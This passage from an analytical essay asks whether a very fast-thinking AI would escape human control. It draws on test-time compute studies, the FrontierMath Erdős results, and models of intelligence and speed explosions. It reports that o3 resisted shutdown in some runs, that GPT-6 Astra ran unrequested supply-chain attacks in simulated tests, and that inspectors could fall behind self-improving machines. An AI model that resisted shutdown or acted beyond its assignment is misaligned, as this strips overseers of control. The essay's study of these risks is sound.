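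Thorstad and Gallow make a persuasive case that the argument alone can't justify a prediction of disaster. But Samuel's claim still fails, because it requires that machines never overstep what their makers intended, and even a weak tendency to do so refutes it. Experiments are needed to find out how often real systems overstep.

### Models that exceed their instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group, gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's model o3 prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs in which its instructions explicitly told it to allow one. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test and made clear that the shutdown took priority over the unfinished problems, the resistance disappeared. The first result looks like the coffee robot, but the original instructions may simply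 have left it unclear which of two orders mattered more, much as with the robot circling the pool.

The UK's AI Security Institute has compared two newer models in simulated computer networks. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The tests harmed no real systems, although OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation in July.

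The newer and more capable model thus went beyond its assignment between four and five times as often, which counts against the expectation that more capable machines behave better. The figures don't give the rate for ordinary customers, who use Astra with the filters on. They also count completed attacks, which require skill as well as a readiness to go beyond the assignment. The results would look the same if both models tried equally often and Sol usually failed.

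OpenAI had a related problem with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved its plan to release the model to the public in October 2026 because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Reuters relayed in September. OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding the model fit for release, which makes the unfavourable result easier to believe.

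None of this isolates the effect of speed. Astra and Sol differ in training, skill and how they weigh instructions, so the effect of any difference in speed can't be separated from the effects of these. Simulations may also hide the effect of speed. If the simulated network waits for the model's next move, a model that takes a second and one that takes an hour do equally well. Testing speed would require running one model with the same instructions at two speeds, in a setting where defenders act while the model is thinking. Anthropic's faster version of Claude Opus 4.6 could be used to begin such tests, though its factor of 2.5 is far smaller than Samuel's factor of a million.

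## Whether more thinking time can replace ability

Suppose the embezzler from the earlier examples is not very clever. At ordinary speed, his schemes are clumsy and the auditors catch him. If he thought 10,000 times faster, he would have more than a year to think for every hour the auditors have. He could certainly produce more clumsy schemes, but would he ever think of a brilliant one?

If a less able mind can do whatever a more able one can, given enough time, then a speed superintelligence can do everything a quality superintelligence can, and speed alone can make it just as dangerous. Otherwise, speed matters only for minds that are already able enough to do serious harm.

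### A dog with a thousand years

Vinge doubted that speed alone could make up for a lack of ability. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. A dog's mind running at a million times normal speed would live those thousand years in less than nine hours.

He gave no argument for the answer he expected, but it's easy to supply one. A dog can't write down what it learns and build on it later. It also doesn't wonder why the moon changes shape, so it would never try to find out, however long it lived. But this example shows only that some minds are too limited for extra time to help them much. A human-level mind may not be so limited, because people can take notes and ask questions.

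### A person with enough paper

The best argument that more thinking time can replace ability comes from the theory of computation. In 1936, Turing analysed what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper by fixed rules, and argued that a simple machine could do the same. A person can also do what a computer does, because a digital computer works in small steps that can each be done by hand. With enough time and paper, a person could therefore run any program a superintelligent machine runs and get the same answers. If thinking is computation, better thinking seems to be just faster thinking.

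The physicist David Deutsch defends a related view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that people can in principle understand anything that can be understood and that machines could surpass them only in speed and memory. Someone can accept this and still agree with Vinge about the dog, because a dog can't follow written rules.

The argument is right about what is possible in principle, but the work and memory required are enormous. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contains 175 billion adjustable numbers and does about two operations with each of them for every token it writes. A person doing one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 111,000 years per token. Someone who thought a million times faster would need 40 days per token and 55 years for a reply of 500 tokens. The model's numbers would also fill 175 million pages if printed at a thousand to a page.

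A second problem is that the person needs to have the program. There are 2ⁿ possible programs that are *n* bits long, so each additional bit doubles the number to try. A million is roughly 2²⁰, so in the same outside time, someone a million times faster can search through programs only 20 bits longer, or about two and a half letters of ordinary text. Nobody would try every program, but knowing which ones to skip is a large part of what people mean by ability, and the argument assumes the person already has it.

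*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how well language models choose what to try. It analysed 1,338 runs in which AI agents had ten hours to train a smaller model to do better on a test. Between training attempts, an agent could adjust its current strategy or switch to another, for example by using a different training method. Agents switched in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%).

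In a follow-up experiment, a second agent gave the first one advice. The first agent took all 22 suggestions for adjusting its strategy and none of the 21 for switching to a different one. On the hardest test, problems from an American school mathematics competition called the AIME, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. When a person told the agent to switch strategy partway through, it did up to 17.44 percentage points better than when it continued by itself with the same remaining budget.

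These agents could carry out a better strategy, but extra time didn't lead them to choose one. The follow-up experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so this limitation may not last. It also offers little protection from a fast machine with poor judgement, because an owner with good judgement can tell it in one sentence which strategy to use.

### Time and strength in games

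Games are a good way to measure how much extra thinking time helps, because every player follows the same rules and the result is clear. In chess, a player rated 200 points higher on the Elo scale can expect to score about 75% in a match. In 1982, Kenneth Thompson had his chess program Belle play against copies of itself that looked further ahead. Each extra half-move of look-ahead added roughly 200 Elo points.

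Searching one half-move deeper took very roughly six times as long. A good club player is rated about 1,000 points below a grandmaster, so a program as strong as the club player would need to search five half-moves deeper to match the grandmaster. That would take 6⁵, or about 7,800, times as long, turning three minutes a move into 16 days. The real figure is probably higher, because in later experiments each extra half-move added less strength as programs looked further ahead.

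In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between thinking time and ability more directly. He trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Training improves a network's judgement of a position. During a game, the program also searches through possible moves, and a longer search is equivalent to more thinking time.

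On a nine-by-nine board, ten times as much training was worth about 15 times as much search. By that rule, a program with a hundredth of its opponent's training could make up for it by searching 225 times as much. But each network's strength levelled off as its search grew. A program with a thousandth of the training would need about 3,400 times as much search, and Jones tested searches only up to 512 times the smallest.

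Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two thirds of the time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told him about a simple game that gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has computing power, and the highest number wins. In this game, a weak player can always catch up by drawing more numbers.

That changes if the players draw from different ranges. Suppose the person's numbers run from 0 to 1 and the dog's only from 0 to 0.5. The dog can draw a million numbers and still lose 99.9% of the time to a person who draws ten. Jones's Hex programs were more like people with different numbers of draws, because he gave them all the same good search method, so they never had to work out which computation to run.

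A faster worker can also lead on short jobs but fall behind on longer ones. In 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave AI agents and 61 human experts a test called RE-Bench, made up of seven research-engineering tasks. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours, and scored twice as high when both had 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than people, but they made poorer use of the extra hours. Current agents are much better, so the scores themselves are mainly of historical interest.

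### How much longer reasoning helps language models

Developers now let customers choose how long a model reasons before it answers, which makes it easier to measure how much thinking time helps. *Think Fast* (2026) provides a baseline by testing models that answer without writing out any reasoning. It estimates that under this condition GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about three minutes, though the plausible range runs from under a minute to an hour.

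More reasoning raises scores considerably at first. *Exstill* (2026) cites DeepSeek's results for its V4.1-Flash model, which averaged 67.1% on eight reasoning tests at a low effort setting and 76.3% at a high one. At the high setting, the model wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens and made just over a quarter fewer errors.

More thinking can raise a model's score by about as much as the gap between two leading models. In *GIM* (2026), a test of 820 problems, the models that benefited most gained 0.6 to 0.9 points between their low and high thinking settings, on a scale where all the models together spanned about three. Scores rose most on questions that required reasoning and least on questions that required knowledge, as one would expect, since thinking longer can't help a model remember a fact it never learned.

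Gains from more thinking time tend to level off. GPT 5.4 Pro improved by only 0.012 points between its two highest settings in the same test, well within the margin of error. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that accuracy on two sets of easier mathematics problems stopped rising after 256 tokens, or about 190 words. On the harder AIME problems, many runs never settled on an answer at any budget up to 10,000 tokens. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and concluded that extra computing could not make up for a model's lack of ability on problems that were too hard for it.

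Longer reasoning may also do harm. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that models abandon correct answers more often when they reason for longer. This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning causes the mistakes, because harder problems could produce both.

Some of these limits may come from stopping too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran up to 12 leading models on seven difficult tests, allowing between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. The models could summarise their earlier work and submit answers repeatedly. Scores on several tests, including ones in advanced mathematics and cybersecurity, kept rising well past the budgets evaluators normally allow.

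McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher than older ones at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Extra time helped the better models more. If time could fully replace ability, the older models should have caught up as budgets grew. Some of the gains did not come from thinking alone, because in many runs the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct.

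### One long thought or many short ones

A model can use a million tokens on one long chain of reasoning or on a thousand short ones. A faster machine can finish a longer chain in an hour, whereas running many short chains at once only takes more machines. If the short chains always did as well as the long one, adding machines could provide any benefit that speed does.

Adding people helps little when each step depends on the one before, as in a treasure hunt where each clue leads to the next. But a fast worker can do a group's separate jobs one after another. *Superintelligence 5* therefore suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything, though real groups also benefit from their members knowing different things.

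Some problems for language models are like the treasure hunt. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let Me Think!* that for certain puzzles about whether two points in a network are connected, one long chain of reasoning can be worth exponentially many short ones. To see how, imagine a path with 20 forks, where one branch at each fork is a dead end after a single step. A walker who can turn back needs at most a few dozen steps, while one who can't has to guess right at every fork and has about one chance in a million of getting through.

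Experiments with longer tasks gave similar results. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model had to carry out many steps in a row without losing its place. Taking a majority vote among many quick answers helped slightly, but far less than using the same number of tokens to reason in sequence. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found that several models did better by repeatedly improving one answer than by voting among separate ones.

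But other studies have found that several short attempts can work better than one long one. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested three fairly small models and found that making them keep thinking could lower their accuracy. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, separate attempts gave about 22% higher accuracy than one prolonged attempt. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that picking the best of many quick answers could beat a single answer with full reasoning, and took less time.

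The type of task explains much of the disagreement. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most when a model only had to answer a question, and least when it had to work in a computer environment where each action changed what it could do next. Running a fraud or breaking into a network is more like the second kind of task. For such tasks, faster thinking probably helps more than more separate attempts, provided the machine can keep a long chain of thought on course.

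### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics lets researchers compare ability, time and repeated attempts on the same problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of Paul Erdős's questions, selected 68 conjectures for a test by the research institute Epoch AI. He chose conjectures that were still open as of August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

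In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so a persuasive but faulty argument received no credit. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

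Further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, raised its total to five. All its results, including the two from the first round, were as follows:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
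| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – | – |

Problem 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the set. Astra found a disproof twice, and each cost more than $300. Its proofs of problems 548 and 571 also cost more than $300, so the larger budgets made a difference in all three cases.

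The comparison with the other models shows that ability matters. Astra once solved problem 74 for $47, while the others failed with $300. Sol's tokens cost about half as much as Astra's, so Sol's budget bought roughly 12 times as many tokens as Astra used in that solution. That solution was the best of six, and Sol had only one attempt, but even Astra's most expensive solution cost less than $300.

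(Astra had more money than intended in the first round, because Epoch's software priced its tokens too low. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by not counting a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405. Astra might still have paced itself differently if it had known its true budget.)

The first round cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and brought the total to five, although some of the money went on solving the same problems again. Repeating an attempt helps only if it has some chance of success. If that chance is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is one in three, ten attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. If *p* is one in 10,000, it takes about 7,000 attempts to reach an even chance, which a very fast machine might manage.

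The 56 unsolved problems could be of either kind. Epoch tried each only two to five times, and a problem with a one-in-five chance of being solved per attempt would still be unsolved after three attempts about half the time. Some failures may also be due to the work of writing proofs in Lean, which extra time would help with. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

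A newer model may have helped more than extra time with Astra. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model, whose results OpenAI published that month. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI did not publish the computing time for each problem. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating claims that one agent solved such problems in a single try as unverified until others can repeat them.

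### Knowing a good answer when you see one

Extra thinking time looks more useful in mathematics than in some other tasks, because a model can check its proofs with the program Lean, and a wrong proof costs only money. A clumsy embezzler can't test a hundred forged transfers on the bank, since the first few would give him away. He has to judge his schemes before he uses them. If his judgement is poor, another thousand years of thought will give him more bad schemes and no way to pick out a good one.

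If a fraudster obtains a copy of a bank's fraud-detection software, he can test every scheme in private. He then needs only enough talent to vary his ideas sensibly until one passes, not enough to think of a brilliant scheme at once. Speed can therefore replace a good deal of ability in a machine that can easily check its own ideas, as long as it can eventually produce a good one.

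## Whether faster thinking speeds up its own improvement

A fast machine that can check its own ideas might use the extra time to design a faster machine. The examples so far have treated the speed-up factor *s* as a fixed number, chosen by whoever bought the hardware. If machines can raise *s* themselves, and each increase brings the next one sooner, people's control lag keeps getting worse without anyone deciding that it should. A machine or its owner could also turn a small lead into a huge one before others had time to respond.

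### Good's last invention

The statistician Good argued several times that clever machines would design cleverer ones. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the explosion might end in utopia or in human extermination, depending on how the machines handled it, so it was important to give them the aim of serving people.

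*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes the steps toward a machine that could design its own successor. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could probably then build one to match a human baby, at many times the cost, and one to match the baby Newton for a little more money. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

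The best-known version of this argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. It would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition. Vinge kept it, but the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), ends the quotation just before it.

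Good's condition that the machine be docile is hard to meet. People would be relying on the machine's advice about how to control it, much as Wiener's Roman relied on his slave. Its successors would have to be docile too. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all of them, and he didn't try to guess what principles they would use. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its docility, the docility would have an 82% chance of lasting 20 generations and a 37% chance of lasting 100.

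Speed has little to do with Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. He expected electronic parts to work about a million times as fast as neurons, but in 1962 he mentioned this only as a reason he might have overestimated the machine's cost. In 1965, he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel" despite its fast parts. Machines that took ten years to design each successor could still produce an intelligence explosion, though it would be slow enough for people to observe as it happened.

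### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put a similar loop into equations. Let *N* be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers, then

*N*′ = *R* *x*

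*x*′ = *A* *N* *x*

In the first equation, money buys researchers, and it buys more of them when computing is cheap. In the second, a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halves the price every four years, which makes *A* equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives d*N*/d*x* = *R*/(*A* *N*), and integrating that gives *N*² − 1 = (2*R*/*A*)(*x* − 1). With this value of *x*, the first equation becomes

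*N*′ = (*A*/2)(*N*² − 1) + *R*

Once *N* is large, its growth rate is proportional to its square, and it reaches infinity at a definite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". He took *R* to be 0.1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity. The infinity point then comes after about 11 years. Most of the growth happens very late. The community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to grow tenfold, and 10.9 years to grow a hundredfold, which is about six weeks before the infinity point.

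Solomonoff warned that infinities like this one usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. His result also depended on computing getting cheaper through technologies that nobody had yet invented. But he thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years very likely, and compared it to giving people relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year. People had used nuclear energy badly even with many years to think about it, so he had reason to worry about how they would cope with such rapid change.

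Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion, but these equations describe explosive growth in the number of researchers, none of whom has to think any faster than before. An owner with enough money could therefore start this kind of explosion with machines that think at human speed.

### Two years, one year, six months

The speed explosion proper, which Chalmers takes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, is simpler. It assumes that computing speed doubles for every two years of the designers' own working time. When machines as able as people take over the design work, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so they do their next two years of work in one calendar year, and the two years after that in six months. The total calendar time in years is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches four but never reaches it.

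| Doublings completed | Speed-up factor | Designers' own time | Outside time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 | 4 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 years | 34 hours short of 4 years |
| 20 | about 1 million | 40 years | 2 minutes short of 4 years |

Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but argues that human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so machines could still go far beyond it in a short time. That seems right, and the worries in earlier sections don't depend on infinite speed. Twenty doublings of human speed would be enough to match Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than its keepers.

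Chalmers also points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion can each happen without the other. A copied brain run on ever faster chips would think faster without becoming more intelligent. If each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, the twentieth is a million times as fast but only 6.7 times as intelligent, if intelligence can be measured on such a scale at all.

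The computer scientist Marcus Hutter observed in 2012 that if a whole society speeds up together, its members don't notice. Each doubling would still seem to them to take two years, and the table's 40 years would feel like 40 years. Outsiders would notice the change. Someone who went on holiday two weeks before the end of the fourth year would leave a society running at 64 times ordinary speed and return to one running at a million times or more.

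Suppose inspectors need a week to examine each new generation. The eighth takes less than six days to design, so from then on they fall behind. They could insist that no machine start on its successor until they have finished, which would add only 20 weeks to the four years for 20 generations. But in a speed explosion, even a short delay can be hard to accept when there are competitors. A rival who skipped the inspections would have a machine running at a million times human speed when the careful developer's ran at 32 times.

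### What decides whether growth runs away

Whether a lead grows like this depends on how strongly speed feeds back into itself. A general way to write the feedback is

d*s*/d*t* = *c* *s*^*p*

where *c* sets the initial pace and *p* is the strength of the feedback. Starting from *s* = 1, the solution for any *p* other than 1 is

*s*^(1−*p*) = 1 + (1 − *p*) *c* *t*

If *p* is above 1, the right-hand side falls to zero when *t* = 1/((*p* − 1)*c*), and *s* then becomes infinite. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

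The speed explosion has *p* = 2 and *c* = ¼ per year. One factor of *s* is there because each stretch of design work multiplies the speed the machine already has, and the other because the machine gets through the work *s* times as fast. With the same *c*, other values of *p* give very different results:

| *p* | Speed after 2 years | After 3.9 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 12 |
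| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1,024 (infinite at 40 years) |
| 2 | 2 | 40 | infinite at 4 years |

The four cases look much alike after two years, so early measurements would be a poor guide to which one people were in.

Suppose one developer starts a month ahead of another. In every row, this makes its machine about 2% faster than the other developer's at the start. If *p* is 1, the machine stays about 2% faster, and if *p* is lower, the advantage shrinks towards nothing. If *p* is 2, the machine is twice as fast as the other a month before its speed reaches infinity, and 31 times as fast the day before.

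Exponential growth is not necessarily explosive. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, remarked on its blog that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially, but nobody calls that a wealth explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the same point in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with doubling every two years it takes 20 years. People who predict an explosion therefore usually assume *p* is above 1. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

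Thorstad considers this an extraordinary assumption that needs extraordinary evidence. He gives the example of world population, which grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century. A well-known model published in 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projections Thorstad cites level off at about 11 billion by 2100. A loop's *p* can be above 1 for decades without staying there, so a period of accelerating progress doesn't show that an explosion will follow.

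### Harder problems

Thorstad's main reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and firms made up for it with enormous amounts of labour and money. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

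He is right that machines would face harder problems too, but a speed explosion can still happen despite a good deal of added difficulty, because the researchers keep getting faster. If each doubling takes *h* times as much of the designers' own time as the one before, it takes *h*/2 times as much outside time, because the designers are working twice as fast. If *h* is below 2, the outside times shrink and add up to a finite total of 2/(1 − *h*/2) years. If *h* is exactly 2, every doubling takes two outside years and growth is only exponential. In the general equation, *p* is 2 − log₂ *h*.

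The chip figures show about 21.5 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while difficulty rose eighteen-fold, or about 14% per doubling. This gives a rough estimate of 1.14 for *h*, which moves the infinity from 4 years to about 4.7. For growth to slow to an ordinary exponential, research productivity would have had to fall about three-million-fold over the same period. The fall in productivity that Thorstad cites against an explosion is therefore far too small to prevent one, as long as the work consists only of thinking.

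This estimate assumes that the future resembles the period from 1971 to 2014. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expected the doubling of transistor counts to end in the 2020s, and that most of the rest thought it already had. If designers are close to the physical limits of chips, *h* will rise steeply. Thorstad's argument is also ultimately about intelligence, for which no comparable record exists. An associate editor of the book containing Good's essay raised the difficulty as early as 1962, in a note saying that even a very good artificial intelligence might fail to solve some problems, such as those in psychical research, for a very long time.

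Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious of the obstacles built into the problem itself. If a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain is only about 21%. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects, since Turing helped to design the computer while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But one example is weak evidence about the returns to ability beyond the human range. His better reply is that even if intelligence levels off, a modest gain combined with a large increase in speed would produce some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

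### Steps that stay slow

The calculation for chips also assumes that every part of the design cycle speeds up. Thorstad uses an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues to show why this assumption matters. If a tenth of a process can't be made faster, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast.

Suppose that manufacturing the new chips takes a tenth of the first two-year round, or about ten weeks, and never gets any faster. Later rounds then shrink towards ten weeks each, and the million-fold machine arrives after 7.6 years instead of four. If manufacturing takes half of the first round, the machine arrives after 22 years. A fixed delay therefore turns an explosion into exponential growth, which the harder problems in the chip record were not enough to do. This makes the process safer, because a small lead no longer grows without limit and inspectors know how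 long they have between generations. But most regulators would still fall far behind a machine that doubles its speed every ten weeks.

Faster chips would speed up some experiments. If a designer tests an idea by running a program, a chip that is twice as fast halves the length of the test, provided the test hasn't grown. However, the designers also run on chips, so using more chips for experiments leaves fewer for designers. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource such as energy, though he expects known energy sources to last for many generations of machines.

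He thinks an explosion is most likely to fail because somebody decides against it. People might refuse to build the machines, or the machines might conclude that creating successors isn't in their interest. Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Even an unselfish machine would have a reason to hesitate, given Bostrom's point about keeping one's present aims, because a successor might not share those aims. The machine would have less reason to hesitate about a pure gain in speed, since running the same mind on a faster chip doesn't change its aims. A speed explosion may therefore be easier to start than an intelligence explosion in this respect.

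### How much of the loop exists

In an email debate about Vinge's ideas, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed whether progress follows the speed of the brains or computers involved. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computer processors had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth. Chollet later argued, also from history, that science already improves its own tools, yet advances at a roughly steady pace while consuming exponentially more resources.

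Hal Finney replied to Hanson that computers might have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to make a difference. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading-group guide as *Superintelligence 5*, gives an example of how weak a feedback loop can be when machines do little of the work. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, Google saves 0.05% of their time, and its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Google does improve its own tools, but the acceleration is too small to notice.

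In Bostrom's account, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. He calls the point after which most of that effort comes from the system itself the "crossover". He thinks the step from human-level machines to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years. The guide's author finds the argument weak. Bostrom expects a human-level machine to gain quickly from reading the internet or from extra hardware, but its developers would probably have used up both of those gains on the way to human level. Adding people to a project also doesn't mean that it will soon contribute more to its own progress than the rest of the world does.

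The arguments on both sides of that dispute depend heavily on how much AI research machines already do. Anthropic said in September 2026 that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which don't measure how quickly the research advances.

Aghion's argument gives a rough ceiling on the speed-up. If the work that Claude leads made up 26% of the time research takes, and Claude finished it instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require machines to do half of the work instantly, and a tenfold gain would require 90%. The share of work can differ a great deal from the share of time, so 1.35 is only a guide. But the ceiling rises faster as the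 share grows. Going from 26% to 50% raises it from 1.35 to 2, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 to 20.

The last few tasks left to people would therefore matter most. Choosing a research direction may be one of them. The AI agents that Lim, Huang and colleagues studied seldom switched strategy on their own and did better when a person told them to switch. As long as a machine needs such advice, the pace of self-improvement depends partly on how often a person provides it.

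## Whether the outside world holds a fast thinker back

However fast a machine thinks, it still has to wait for whatever it needs from the outside world. Advice and parcels take time to arrive, cells take days to grow, and a bank may not move money until the next morning. If most achievements depend on steps like these, speed looks much less frightening, because a mind running a million times faster than a person's would spend nearly all its time waiting.

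### Thinkism

In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly imagined that a machine smarter than people appears in February 2045, and said "not much" would happen the next day. He was replying to a forecast that such a machine would learn to design artificial proteins within hours, order them from laboratories by email and have working nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism".

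Kelly argued that thinking is only part of science, and perhaps a small part. Nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything ever published and thinking about it, because some of the necessary facts haven't been discovered yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell at high speed, but someone has to test the simulation against real cells, which live at their normal speed. Kelly accepted that a superhuman machine would speed science up, but he expected that the speed of physical processes would often limit its progress.

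Kelly's protein example has turned out to be partly wrong. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins so well that two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, and it doesn't need a new experiment for each protein. Existing data contained more than people had extracted from it. But AlphaFold learned from a public database of protein structures that laboratories had spent about fifty years filling, so Kelly was right that the thinking depended on a lot of slow work.

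### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only those parts of a job that the processors can share. Sandberg explains the limit in terms of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Aghion's ceiling on self-improvement rests on the same arithmetic, which applies to any machine that thinks faster but has to wait as long as anyone else. If thinking takes up a share *f* of a job, and the machine does that part *s* times as fast, the whole job goes

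1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast.

If a job takes a person nine days of thinking and one day of waiting, a machine that thinks a million times faster does the thinking in 0.8 seconds but still has to wait a day, so it finishes the job about ten times as fast. A machine that thinks only 30 times faster does the thinking in about seven hours and finishes the job 7.7 times as fast. Raising the speed-up from 30 to a million therefore saves only about seven hours.

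| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 30 times faster | 10,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 23 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 29 | 909 | 999 |
| 100% | 30 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Extreme speeds matter only for jobs that consist almost entirely of thinking.

However, Amdahl's law limits how soon one job can finish, and a machine can work on several jobs at once. Suppose the embezzler needs nine hours to plan a theft and then has to wait an hour for the bank. At 10,000 times the speed, he plans it in about three seconds, and the money arrives about ten times sooner. But he can plan other thefts while he waits, so in a nine-hour day he could plan 10,000 instead of one. He may run out of accounts worth robbing, and the bank may notice, but the hour's wait hardly reduces the total he steals.

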